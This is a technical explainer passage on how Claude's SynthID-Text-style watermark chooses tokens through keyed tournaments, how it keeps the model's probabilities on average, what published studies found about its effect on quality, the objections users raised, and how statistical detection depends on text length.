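Researchers have used this term for several different properties, so Dathathri and colleagues ranked them from weakest to strongest. The weakest concerns a single token. A method has this property if, averaged over all possible seeds, it chooses each token with exactly the probability that the model gave it. In symbols, if p(x) is the model's probability for token x and P(x | r) is the probability that the method chooses x when the seed is r, then

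average over r of P(x | r) = p(x).

Aaronson's method satisfies this condition, as the proof above shows, but the green list does not. SynthID-Text, which picks words through a tournament between candidates, satisfies it when each match has exactly two competitors. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates this theorem, which holds for any set of probabilities and any number of rounds.

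The odds have to match the model's only on average across seeds. For one particular seed, they can be very different. In the first row of Aaronson's table, the model gives "grey" a 40% chance, but with that key and those preceding words the software will choose it every time. In SynthID-Text, the software draws the competing candidates at random, so the choice can still be partly random after the seed is fixed. But each extra round of the tournament usually reduces that randomness. With the 30 rounds that Dathathri and colleagues generally used, the seed almost completely determines most close choices between two words.

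The watermark's "nudge" varies in direction from one choice to the next, so the nudges cancel out over many sentences. This is why Anthropic can refer to a nudge and still deny that it biases Claude towards either word.

### How the words can be random and still detectable

A reader without the key sees only the words, which follow the model's probabilities. A detector with the key also sees the number that belongs to each word. On their own, the numbers are evenly spread between 0 and 1. The watermark is the connection between the words and the numbers, which arises because the rule tends to choose words with high numbers.

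In Aaronson's method, if the chosen word had probability p, its number averages 1/(1 + p), as *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proves. That average is 0.63 for "overcast" at p = 0.6 and 0.71 for "grey" at p = 0.4. Over many such choices, the average would be about 0.66. In text that someone wrote without the key, it should be close to 0.5, because the writer's choices have nothing to do with the numbers. When only one word is possible, p is 1 and the formula also gives 0.5, so that choice leaves no sign of the key.

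Even without a watermark, half of all words have a number above 0.5, so a detector needs many word choices to tell an average of 0.66 from an average of 0.5.

The argument depends on the quality of the pseudorandom numbers. The proofs treat them as truly random, which is standard practice in cryptography. Aaronson told AXRP that a user would basically have to break the pseudorandom function to distinguish his method from ordinary sampling. He was describing individual word choices, and repetition is a separate problem.

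### When the same words come round again

If the same few tokens occur twice in a response, the software computes the same seed twice, so the two choices that follow are connected in a way they would not be in ordinary sampling. In the worst case, Aaronson's method can get stuck in a loop where the same phrase keeps leading to the same next word. Each choice still satisfies the single-token condition, but the response as a whole no longer has the same probability as it would without the watermark.

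Dathathri and colleagues prevent this with repeated context masking. The software keeps a list of the token sequences it has already used for seeds in the current response. When one recurs, the software picks the next token by ordinary random sampling. With this addition, SynthID-Text meets a stronger condition called single-sequence non-distortion, which means that, averaged over seeds, every complete response is exactly as probable as it would be without the watermark.

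This guarantee covers one response at a time. If a user sends the same prompt twice or clicks a button to regenerate an answer, Aaronson's method in its basic form gives the same answer again, because the key, the words and the probabilities are all the same. Aaronson suggested mixing in some ordinary randomness, though this weakens the mark. TextSeal, which Sander and colleagues developed at Meta, instead switches at random between two keys.

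SynthID-Text's random draws let it give different answers to the same prompt, but the answers tend to differ less when its tournament has more rounds. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) note that methods of this family make repeated responses to one prompt more alike if the key stays the same. They describe this as a loss of variety across responses, with no change to any single response. A user could not notice it from one answer, but someone who asks for a slogan in fifty separate requests might get fewer distinct ideas.

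Developers can extend the masking to several responses. This preserves more of the variety but makes the watermark harder to detect and the software more complex. Dathathri and colleagues used the single-response guarantee in their main experiments. They also describe a distortionary configuration with more than two competitors in each match, which strengthens the watermark but somewhat reduces quality. Anthropic's description of Claude's watermark matches the non-distortionary kind, but the company has not published its settings.

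## How does the tournament method pick each word?

SynthID-Text picks each token through a knockout tournament. The software draws the competitors at random from the model's next-token distribution, so likely tokens get more places, and the secret key determines which token wins each match. In tests by Dathathri and colleagues, this watermark was easier to detect than one made with Aaronson's rule in texts of the same length, and the advantage was greatest when the model had less choice.

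### The steps of a tournament

For each new token, the published algorithm works as follows:

1. The software computes a seed from the key and the last few tokens.
2. It draws 2ᵐ candidates from the next-token distribution, where m is the number of rounds. The same token can come up many times.
3. It uses the seed to give every token a score for the first round, called a g-value. This is usually 0 or 1, with equal chance.
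4. It sorts the candidates into random pairs. In each pair, the candidate with the higher g-value goes through. If there is a tie, the software picks one of the two at random.
5. It pairs the winners again and compares new g-values. This continues for m rounds, until one candidate is left. That candidate becomes the next token.

Dathathri and colleagues call each round a layer. To get a token's g-value, the software hashes the token, the layer and the seed into a large whole number, then scales that number to between 0 and 1. In the usual setting, results in the lower half become a g-value of 0 and results in the upper half become a g-value of 1. All copies of a token have the same g-value, so the key doesn't affect a match between two copies.

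As an example, take Raschka's four weather words and a tournament with three layers, which needs eight candidates. The g-values here are invented.

| Word | Model's probability | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| gloomy | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| cloudy | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the software draws "grey" four times, "overcast" three times and "gloomy" once. In the first layer, "overcast" beats "grey" in three matches. The fourth match, between "grey" and "gloomy", is tied at 0, and the software happens to pick "gloomy". In the second layer, "gloomy" beats one copy of "overcast", while the other two copies meet each other. In the final, "overcast" beats "gloomy" 1 to 0.

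The winning word had g-values of 1, 0 and 1, an average of 0.67. Words chosen without the key would average 0.5 over many choices. "Cloudy" had the best g-values but could not win because the software did not draw it.

### How one layer changes the odds

The effect of the key is easiest to calculate for a single layer and two words. Suppose again that the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4. The software draws two candidates. Both are "overcast" with probability 0.36, both are "grey" with probability 0.16, and they differ with probability 0.48. The g-values affect the choice only when the candidates differ.

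If only "overcast" has a g-value of 1, it wins every mixed match, so its chance of being picked is 0.36 + 0.48 = 0.84. If only "grey" has a g-value of 1, "overcast" loses every mixed match and its chance is 0.36. If the g-values are equal, "overcast" wins half the mixed matches and its chance stays at 0.60.

| g-value of overcast | g-value of grey | Chance of overcast | Chance of grey |
|---|---|---|---|
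| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average is the model's own probability. This makes the method non-distortionary for a single token.

### How much evidence one layer leaves

The evidence of the watermark is that the chosen token tends to have a g-value of 1. In the table, the probability of this is 0 in the first case, 1 in the second, 0.84 in the third and 0.64 in the fourth. The average is 0.62, compared with 0.5 for unmarked text.

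A general formula follows from the same reasoning. The two candidates are the same token with probability Σp², the sum of the squares of all the token probabilities. In that case, the winner's g-value is 1 half the time. If the candidates are different tokens, the winner has a 1 unless both g-values are 0, so the chance is 3/4. Combining the two cases gives

expected g-value = ½ · Σp² + ¾ · (1 − Σp²) = ½ + (1 − Σp²)/4.

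The signal therefore depends on how likely two independent draws are to differ. The formula gives these values for several distributions:

| Next-token distribution | Σp² | Expected g-value |
|---|---|---|
| One token is certain | 1 | 0.500 |
| Two tokens at 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.505 |
| Two tokens at 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.520 | 0.620 |
| The four weather words | 0.365 | 0.659 |
| 100 equally likely tokens | 0.010 | 0.748 |

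One layer can raise the expected g-value to at most 0.75, however many words are plausible. A token with a probability of 0.99 leaves almost no evidence of the watermark, so exact facts and code carry little of it.

*More Haste, Less Speed* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the expected g-value cannot exceed ¾ − ¼e^(−H), where H is the entropy calculated with natural logarithms instead of base 2. For the two weather words, this limit is 0.622, just above the actual value.

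The formula assumes that g-values of 0 and 1 are equally likely. Other proportions would work, but *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026) proved that equal chances make the mark easiest to detect. Intuitively, this is because the key decides a match only when the two g-values differ. If the chance of a 1 is q, two different tokens have different g-values with probability 2q(1 − q), which is highest when q is one half.

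Using three candidates in each match instead of two would strengthen the watermark, raising the expected g-value for the weather words from 0.62 to 0.68. But it would also lower the average probability of "overcast" from 0.6 to 0.588, which is why the three-candidate configuration counts as distortionary.

### Thirty layers without a billion candidates

Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 tournament layers. If run literally, a tournament of that size would require drawing 2³⁰ (1,073,741,824) candidates for every token. Blopig describes Claude as drawing "a handful" of candidates, which would fit a tournament of only two or three layers.

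In practice, software can calculate how each layer changes the probabilities and skip the matches altogether. For g-values of 0 and 1, the new probability of token x after one layer is

p′(x) = p(x) · (1 + g(x) − G),

where g(x) is the token's g-value and G is the total probability of all tokens with a g-value of 1. When only "overcast" has a 1, G is 0.6, and the formula gives 0.6 × (1 + 1 − 0.6) = 0.84, as before. The software puts the new probabilities through the same formula with the next layer's g-values. After the last layer, it draws one token from the final distribution.

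*On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (He, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament this way, as a chain of updates followed by a random draw. The public code also uses the g-values to adjust the token probabilities directly, according to its documentation, Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*. Dathathri and colleagues limited the model to its 100 most likely tokens, so 30 layers needed at most 3,000 g-values for each new token.

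A rare word with a probability of one in a million would make up about a thousand of the billion imaginary candidates. It could win with an unusually good set of g-values, but averaged over all seeds it would still win only one time in a million. If top_k or top_p has already excluded a word, it isn't among the candidates, because the watermark comes after those settings.

### Why later layers add less

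The first layer tends to remove words with a g-value of 0 and leave more copies of words with a 1. The second layer therefore has more matches between two copies of the same word, and the key cannot influence the outcome of those matches. Dathathri and colleagues describe this as each layer using up some of the available entropy.

Applying the update formula repeatedly to "overcast" at 0.6 and "grey" at 0.4, and averaging over all possible g-values, gives these approximate results:

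| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected g-value of the chosen word | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The average over all 30 layers is about 0.54. By the end, the seed largely determines the choice. Two independent draws would agree 52% of the time before the tournament, while two draws with the same seed would agree about 97% of the time after 30 layers.

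Chen and colleagues proved that this decline is general. A non-distortionary layer can raise the entropy for some seeds, but on average it cannot increase the entropy or the signal left for the next layer. They also measured detection in 250-token texts, with a threshold that allowed one false alarm per 10,000 unmarked texts. For a small Llama model, the detector found 88.2% of marked texts with 20 layers and 88.4% with 30. For a Mistral model, it found 85.5% with 25 layers but 83.2% with 30.

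Omidi and colleagues explain how extra layers can make detection worse. If the detector averages all the g-values, a late layer adds as much random noise as an early one but hardly any signal. A detector that accounts for how informative each layer is avoids this loss, though it eventually stops improving as layers are added.

Chen and colleagues partly remedied this by making each layer weaker. At every step they mixed the watermarked probabilities with the unwatermarked ones in a ratio of 80 to 20, which keeps the method non-distortionary. Each layer then uses less entropy and leaves more for later layers. With 30 layers, detection rose from 88.4% to 90.5% for the Llama model and from 83.2% to 87.4% for the Mistral model. These modest gains suggest that the published settings are not the best possible.

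### What happens when the same few tokens recur

A recipe might contain the words "add a pinch of" twice. If the seed depends on the previous four tokens and each of these words is one token, both occurrences produce the same g-values. Suppose the model gives "salt" a probability of 0.6 and "pepper" 0.4 each time. With ordinary sampling, the recipe would name the same seasoning twice in 52% of cases. With a 30-layer tournament, it would do so in about 97%. Repeated context masking prevents this by skipping the watermark when the preceding tokens have already produced a seed. In the recipe, the key would influence the first seasoning but not the second. The second choice would then provide no evidence of the watermark, so a text full of stock phrases has a weaker mark than a less repetitive text of the same length.

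The software keeps a list of used token groups, and a parameter K sets how many responses the list covers. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used K = 1, so the software started a new list for each response. If it never cleared the list, the word after "on the other hand" would carry the mark only in the first response that contained the phrase. The public code also limits its memory by storing used groups in a list of fixed size.

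### How it works with a faster way of generating text

Large models are slow partly because they normally have to run once for every token. Speculative sampling reduces the number of runs. A smaller draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single run.

Suppose the draft model proposes a token to which it gives probability q and the large model gives probability p. Under the usual rule, the software accepts the token if p is at least q, and otherwise accepts it with probability p/q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens whose probability the draft model underestimated. The finished text follows the large model's probabilities exactly.

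A watermark complicates this procedure because accepting and rejecting tokens adds randomness of its own. Dathathri and colleagues proposed two ways to combine them:

- The high-detectability version preserves the full strength of the watermark but may accept fewer of the proposed tokens, which makes generation slower.
- The fast version keeps the usual acceptance rate if the watermark is non-distortionary, but the mark may be harder to detect.

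The conflict arises because a watermark turns open choices into nearly settled ones. If the two models have slightly different probabilities, the same g-values can lead them to different words, and the software then has to reject the draft. *Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency* describes how the most efficient schemes avoid this. They use the watermark to guide the draft model's choice, but base the acceptance rule on the original, unmarked probabilities. As a result, the key has less control over which tokens end up in the text.

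The same 2026 paper plots the trade-off as a curve showing the strongest possible watermark at each level of efficiency. *Watermarkable Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling via Poisson Processes* (2026) found the expected trade-off in earlier schemes and tested an alternative that takes its random numbers from a different kind of keyed process.

Dathathri and colleagues tested the fast version with two of Google's open models, using Gemma 7B as the large model and Gemma 2B as the draft model, which proposed three tokens at a time. The large model accepted draft tokens at a very similar rate with and without the watermark. Anthropic has not said whether Claude uses speculative sampling. If it does, Anthropic has had to make the same choice between speed and the strength of the watermark.

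### How much time the tournament takes

Gemma 7B, running on four of Google's AI chips without speculative sampling, took 15.527 milliseconds to generate a token. Adding a 30-layer tournament increased this by 0.57%, to 15.615 milliseconds. A 500-token answer takes nearly eight seconds, and the tournament adds about 0.04 seconds to that.

In the same test, simpler watermarks added less delay, with 0.26% for Aaronson's method and 0.28% for a green list. The watermarking work for each token does not grow with the size of the model, so the relative delay should be even smaller for models much larger than Gemma 7B. Anthropic has not published a measurement for Claude, but this evidence makes its claim of a negligible effect on speed plausible.

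### What "a version of" leaves open

Anthropic describes Claude's watermark as "a version of the SynthID-Text approach". That identifies the general method but leaves several settings open:

| Setting | Published method | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 30 in most experiments | More layers add evidence, but less and less of it |
| Preceding tokens in the seed | 4 | More tokens make the mark easier to detect but easier to damage |
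| Candidates in each match | 2 | Three or more strengthen the mark but change the model's odds |
| Repeated context masking | Within one response | A longer memory preserves variety but weakens the mark |
| Keys | A private set for each model, or a shared set | Sharing lets one detector cover several models |

Anthropic has not disclosed its choice for any of them. It says the seed depends on "a few words that come before", which could mean four tokens, but also three or six. In the help article, Anthropic promises more detailed technical guidance as it becomes available.

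Versions of the method can vary widely. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) adapts SynthID-Text to hide a message of 16 to 64 bits in a text, and that variant is easiest to detect with about 100 layers. Anthropic says Claude's mark contains no identifying information, which rules out using such a message to identify users, but we can't tell from this how many layers Claude's version has.

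It is also unclear how Anthropic manages its keys. In the public code, the "key" is a list of numbers, one for each layer, and Hugging Face recommends 20 to 30 of them. It also advises giving each model its own private configuration, although models that split text into tokens the same way can share one. Anthropic refers to "our key", which could mean one list shared by all Claude models or a collection of lists. It has not said whether or how often it changes its keys. A leak of a single long-lived key would affect every marked text, but if keys changed often, a detector would have to try many of them on each passage.

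Anthropic's description of the watermark fits a tournament with two candidates per match better than one with three or more. But the description is about individual word choices, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic uses repeated context masking. Blopig says, on a related point, that the detector can overstate how certain its result is if it counts the same group of tokens several times.

Anthropic says in its August explainer that where an exact output is required, "the watermark isn't applied", but the published software has no such rule. It runs the tournament at every position except after repeated contexts, although the tournament has almost no effect when one token is nearly certain. Anthropic may be describing that lack of effect, or it may have added a rule that switches the watermark off when entropy is low.

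Anthropic also warns that non-default sampling settings can make the mark unreliable in six older models, which is harder to explain. SynthID-Text works at any temperature above zero, any top_p above zero and any top_k of at least 2. Lowering these settings weakens the mark because it leaves less entropy, but raising them should generally strengthen it. Since the warning covers any change from the default, it suggests that either Anthropic is being cautious or its software for those models differs from the published version.

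## Does the watermark change what Claude writes?

The watermark affects which words Claude picks in a given answer, but the published evidence suggests that it doesn't make individual answers noticeably worse. Google DeepMind found no loss of quality in its tests of SynthID-Text. Outside tests mostly had similar results, although one found a small drop in correctness for one of two models. All these tests used other companies' models, and Anthropic has published no data on Claude. One acknowledged drawback of the method is that repeated answers to the same prompt resemble each other more than they otherwise would.

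### Anthropic's internal tests

According to the August explainer, Anthropic tested the watermark internally and saw no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text. It did not say how many answers it compared, which models and tasks it used or how it measured creativity. The help article still contained no test data on 3 December.

The summary of Anthropic's explainer says that the watermark has no "practical impact" on quality, but a later passage says that it has no impact at all. Tests can support the first claim but can't establish the second, because any test would miss a small enough effect.

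For detailed evidence, Anthropic points to two studies by Google DeepMind.

### The Gemini experiment

Dathathri and colleagues ran the larger study on Google's Gemini chatbot. They sent a random fraction of users' queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

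The random assignment and the range of real requests make this strong evidence against any large loss of quality, but it is weaker evidence about style. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* objected that a chatbot user's thumbs-up is a poor measure of good writing. Someone who asked how to unblock a sink will probably judge the answer by whether the advice works, and may not notice a slightly clumsy sentence.

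The 20 million figure also counts responses, while the rates cover only those that users rated. If 1% of responses received a rating and 80% of the ratings were positive, the experiment could measure the difference in thumbs-up rates only to within about 0.35 percentage points, which is too imprecise to detect a watermark that spoiled one answer in a thousand.

### Human raters and automatic tests

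In the smaller study, Dathathri and colleagues asked people to compare watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side. Google's Gemma 7B answered 3,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of questions that call for several sentences of explanation. The raters judged grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality. They showed no significant preference on any of the five, whether or not ties were counted.

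With one comparison per question and no ties, a study of this size can measure a preference to within about 1.8 percentage points, so it could miss a very slight preference for unwatermarked text, but probably not one that an ordinary reader would care about.

404 Media highlighted two answers from this study, one using "respiratory failure" and the other "cessation of breathing". The phrases differ in tone, but two unwatermarked answers to the same question would differ in similar ways, so the pair doesn't show that the watermark made either answer worse.

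The paper also reports automatic tests. One used perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text of T tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ ln pₜ),

where pₜ is the probability that the model gave to the token at position t. If a watermark kept steering a model towards unlikely words, perplexity would rise. Dathathri and colleagues found no significant change in perplexity, or in scores on standard benchmarks of a model's abilities.

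### Tests by outsiders

Nemecek and colleagues tested the public SynthID-Text code on two other open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 open-ended questions, they generated one watermarked answer and two unwatermarked ones. Comparing the two unwatermarked answers showed how much answers vary without a watermark.

Most comparisons between watermarked and unwatermarked answers ended in a tie. Overall, the watermarked answers had win rates of 50.1% and 51.5% for the two models, where 50% means no preference. A watermarked answer was about as similar in meaning to an unwatermarked one as the two unwatermarked answers were to each other, to within half of one percent.

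Their results on correctness were less reassuring. The watermark lowered one model's score by a few percentage points, with no measurable drop for the other. This kind of error can be easy to miss in answers to open-ended questions, because an answer may read well and still be wrong.

In *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text*, Goedecke ran a more informal test, an online quiz with ten questions. Each question had three answers from the open model Qwen3-30B, and readers had to guess which one carried a SynthID-Text watermark. Random guessing would average 3.33 out of 10.

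The first 278 participants averaged 3.92, but the watermarked answer was option A in six of the ten questions, so people who always chose A scored 6. After Goedecke reshuffled the options, 73 participants averaged 3.4. The average later settled at 3.44 over about 4,700 responses. With that many responses, even this small excess over chance is unlikely to be luck. Goedecke again suspected that some people had chosen A throughout, which would now score 4. This would explain the excess if about one participant in six had done it. If some readers did notice a real difference, it helped them very little.

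### One token, one response or many

A mathematical guarantee can cover all of a model's output, which tests can only sample. SynthID-Text can offer several levels of guarantee, depending on its settings. The levels differ in what keeps the same probability as it would have without the watermark, averaged over all possible keys.

| Level | What keeps its probability | What it requires | What can still go wrong |
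|---|---|---|---|
| One token | Each possible next token | Two candidates per match | Recurring phrases can lead to loops |
| One response | Each possible complete response | Also skipping the watermark when a context recurs in the response | Separate responses can resemble each other |
| K responses | Each possible series of K responses | Also remembering contexts across K responses | The watermark is harder to detect, and responses further apart can still be linked |

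The guarantee for one response has a useful consequence for quality. Let q(y) be the quality of a response y on any scale, such as an exam mark or a novelist's opinion. If P(y) is the model's normal probability of giving that response and Pₖ(y) is its probability with key k, then

average over k of Σ Pₖ(y) · q(y) = Σ P(y) · q(y).

The expected quality of Claude's writing is the same with and without the watermark. This is true however quality is measured, so it holds even if thumbs-up ratings are a bad measure of writing.

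The watermark is unbiased only on average over keys. A company doesn't choose a new key for every answer, and with a fixed key the same few tokens always produce the same seed. If Claude's seed depends on four tokens, the watermark pushes every answer that reaches "today was cold and" towards the same word for as long as that key is in use. Anthropic's statement that the watermark doesn't bias Claude towards "overcast" or "grey" is therefore true in general, but there can be a bias after a particular phrase.

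Across varied texts, these pushes should help about as often as they hurt. On a narrow set of questions they may not cancel out, especially if the same phrase comes before the crucial word in many answers. This could partly explain why Nemecek and colleagues saw correctness drop for only one model, though a different key might have produced a small gain.

### Less variety between answers

Dathathri and colleagues acknowledged that the guarantee for one response still allows "some reduction to inter-response diversity". Two answers to the same prompt start from the same tokens, so with the same key, the software computes the same seed at the first point where more than one word is possible and pushes both answers towards the same word. If both answers contain the same word there, the next seed is the same too. Once the answers diverge, the preceding tokens differ and the software computes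 separate seeds until the two texts happen to share a phrase again.

The effect is therefore strongest in short texts. Take the earlier example of a choice between two words with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, where two answers agree 52% of the time without the watermark and about 97% of the time with a 30-layer tournament. If every open choice in a text is like this, the chance that two answers are identical is:

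| Open choices in the text | Without the watermark | With the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 97% |
| 10 | 0.14% | 74% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 5% |

Choices in real text are less uniform, so these numbers only illustrate the pattern. A one-line answer might come out the same repeatedly, but a long essay would usually differ somewhere.

Quality tests that use one answer per prompt can't detect this loss of variety. *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (2026) recommends generating several answers to each prompt, measuring how much their wording overlaps (a measure called self-BLEU), and averaging the results over many prompts. The paper found that methods with equally detectable watermarks face a trade-off between quality and variety. Aaronson's basic method is the extreme case because it gives identical answers when a prompt is repeated. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text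 preserves more variety than Aaronson's method at the same level of detectability.

The loss of variety between responses doesn't affect someone who asks Claude a question once, but it matters to developers who generate several attempts at a problem and keep the best. If each attempt has a 40% chance of success, five independent attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one success, while five identical attempts have only a 40% chance. With the watermark, the chance would fall in between, probably close to 92% for long solutions. Anthropic has not published a figure for Claude.

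### How far the results apply to Claude

Dathathri and colleagues published their results in 2024, and the models they tested are much older than today's Claude models. They note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, which leaves a watermark fewer choices to influence. A watermark may therefore affect Claude's writing less than that of the models they tested.

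These studies didn't cover some of the work people now use Claude for. An agent can work on a task for hours, generating many responses, and one unlucky choice early on may affect everything that follows. The guarantee for one response doesn't cover the whole series. If a step fails and the agent tries again, the watermark might also make it more likely to repeat the same approach, although the error message would usually change the model's probabilities. The studies also didn't cover long fiction, where someone reading a whole novel could notice recurring phrases that nobody would see in a single answer.

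Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026), a study of watermarks in medical answers, applied the watermark to both the reasoning and the final answer by default. A different word in the reasoning could lead to a different conclusion, so a test of Claude would have to account for this. Anthropic says that the watermark applies to all text its supported models generate, but hasn't specifically said whether that includes reasoning. It also hasn't disclosed the settings that the mathematical guarantees depend on.

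Nemecek and colleagues say that comparing matched outputs with the watermark on and off, under a fixed procedure, would settle whether it affects quality. Anthropic could easily produce these outputs, but outsiders can't switch the watermark off. They can partly get around this with older Claude models, which people used for months before Anthropic added the watermark. Anyone who saved their prompts and answers from that period could run the same prompts again, though other changes to the service might affect the comparison. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test.

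### What users objected to

Many users reacted angrily in August 2026. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, concluded from a quick survey that most of the concern came from doubts that the method has no downsides.

The technology blogger Gruber (2026) argued in *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity" are close in meaning, but a careful writer might want only one of them. Gruber wanted Claude to always choose the best word, and thought a watermark must sometimes make it choose a worse one.

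Gruber described a green-list watermark, which changes the model's probabilities. In an explainer published before Gruber's essay, Anthropic said that its method changes only the source of the randomness. Aaronson added in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* that the watermark had no original text to damage, since the unmarked version was "only ever a cloud of probabilities in the first place".

In Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026), Gruber accepted that models choose words at random and that always taking the most likely word gives worse prose. But he argued that ordinary randomness is there to improve the writing, whereas the watermark's randomness serves another purpose and so probably makes the writing slightly worse. That doesn't follow, because prose benefits from the spread of word choices, which is the same whether the numbers come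 from an ordinary generator or a secret key. Gruber also said that Anthropic would show examples if the quality really were unchanged. That is a fair request, and Anthropic has not met it.

Anthropic invited some of this criticism by saying that the watermark uses "low-stakes choices". In the published method, the software cannot detect whether a choice matters. It acts wherever the model rates several words as plausible, including when the model is unsure of a fact and one of the words is wrong. Without the watermark, an ordinary random number would determine the choice, with the same average risk of error.

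Other users objected to the tampering itself. Mowshowitz quoted Eleanor Berger, who would not accept a company altering a model's output for purposes other than the customer's, even harmlessly, and said such changes would push her towards open models. Gruber similarly objected to secret marks that only the provider can check. Anthropic says in its explainer that the watermark adds nothing to the text and that EU law requires marking. Neither point really answers this objection, which is about control rather than quality. Mowshowitz replied that every model already reflects countless decisions that its developer didn't make for the customer's benefit, including legal requirements and safety measures.

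The lack of an opt-out bothered writers in particular. Rands in Repose's *No way to opt out* (2026) was written by an author who used Claude to edit books and paid for one of its more expensive plans. The author complained that no plan, including business plans, let customers turn the watermark off, and that proofreading could mark a person's own work. GeekWire also noted that users had never opted in.

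Anthropic's explainer doesn't mention an opt-out, only that Anthropic has no durable way yet to limit the watermark by region. In the EU, an opt-out would be hard to reconcile with the duty to mark. Elsewhere, as United Nations University noted, marking is Anthropic's choice. An opt-out would make the watermark less useful because it would mostly attract people who don't want Claude's involvement detected, though Anthropic hasn't made this argument.

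Anthropic replied that the watermark affects only words Claude chooses, so light proofreading may leave too little of it to detect. Writers who want to avoid even a trace can ask Claude to list the errors and then, as Mowshowitz suggested, correct the text themselves.

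## How is the watermark detected, and how certain is the result?

A detector uses the key to measure how closely a text's words fit the pattern, then compares that with the fit expected by chance. A few hundred tokens of varied prose are usually enough for a confident result, but short or predictable texts often aren't. Anthropic lets selected organisations use its detector but has not published the detector's error rates, so the best available figures come from tests on other companies' models.

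### From a text to a score

The published procedure has five steps:

1. The software splits the text into tokens in the same way as the model that may have written it.
2. At each position, it combines the key with the preceding tokens to recompute the seed.
3. It uses the seed to look up the g-values of the token that appears there. With 30 layers, each token gets 30 values, usually 0 or 1.
4. It averages all these values to get the text's score.
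5. It flags the text if the score is above a chosen threshold.

For a text of T tokens and a tournament of m layers, Dathathri and colleagues define the score as

Score = (1/(mT)) · Σₜ Σₗ gₗ(xₜ, rₜ),

where xₜ is the token at position t, rₜ is its seed and gₗ is its g-value in layer l.

In the earlier three-layer example, "overcast" had g-values of 1, 0 and 1. Suppose the next three tokens have g-values of (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1). Seven of the twelve values are 1, so the score is 0.58. Unmarked text averages 0.50, but four tokens of it would score at least 0.58 about 39% of the time, the same chance as getting seven or more heads in twelve coin tosses. Four tokens are therefore too few to show whether the text is watermarked.

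Detection takes little compute because the detector doesn't have to run the model. Sander and colleagues measured 0.007 milliseconds per token for the basic test of their watermark, TextSeal, which works similarly to Claude's.

In unmarked text, each g-value is effectively a coin toss, no matter who wrote the text or in what language. Unlike software that analyzes style, a watermark detector should therefore be no more likely to flag non-native speakers than anyone else.

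Repetitive text is an exception, because one chance match can count repeatedly. For example, a human-written basketball report in He et al. contains "during the second half" 15 times. To avoid this problem, Sander et al. count each combination of preceding tokens and next token only once.

### Why length matters

Suppose the watermark has 30 layers and the g-values average 0.52 in marked text, compared with 0.50 in unmarked text. An average of 0.52 would fit a text in which about half the word choices are as open as the one between "overcast" and "grey" and the rest are nearly forced.

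The average of n coin tosses has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, which measures how far it typically strays from 0.50 by chance. A text of T tokens has 30T g-values. The marked text's distance from chance, in standard deviations, is therefore

z = (0.52 − 0.50) / (0.5/√(30T)) = 0.04 · √(30T).

| Tokens | Standard deviations above chance | Unmarked texts that score this high | Marked texts caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Marked texts caught at a 0.01% false-positive rate |
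|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 | 6% | 22% | 1.5% |
| 200 | 3.1 | 0.1% | 78% | 27% |
| 800 | 6.2 | About 3 in 10 billion | Over 99.9% | 99% |

The last two columns assume that the scores of marked texts vary as much as those of unmarked texts. The EU's Code of Practice requires a watermark only in texts longer than 200 tokens. At that length, the detector in this example would still miss about one marked text in five.

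Because of the square root, doubling the distance from chance takes four times as much text. Detecting a weaker mark also takes much more text. If the average were 0.51 instead of 0.52, reaching 3.1 standard deviations would take 800 tokens instead of 200.

Unmarked text around a marked passage makes detection harder. In this example, 400 marked tokens on their own would score 4.4 standard deviations above chance, but a 4,000-token report containing them would score only 1.4 above. Sander and colleagues found a similar effect when they placed 400 tokens marked with TextSeal in Wikipedia articles. Testing the whole document no longer gave a significant result once it reached about 4,000 tokens, but a detector that also searched shorter stretches could still find the passage in a 12,000-token document.

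But searching increases the risk of false alarms. A detector that runs 100 independent tests, each with a 1% false-positive rate, has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, so it needs a much stricter threshold for each test. The same applies to a company that tries several keys on one text.

### Ways to score a text

A plain average is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the text. Sander and colleagues convert it into a p-value, which is the share of unmarked texts that would score at least as high by chance. For SynthID-Text, they first add up the scores of N tokens to get a total S. If one unmarked token has an average score of μ₀ and a standard deviation of σ₀, then

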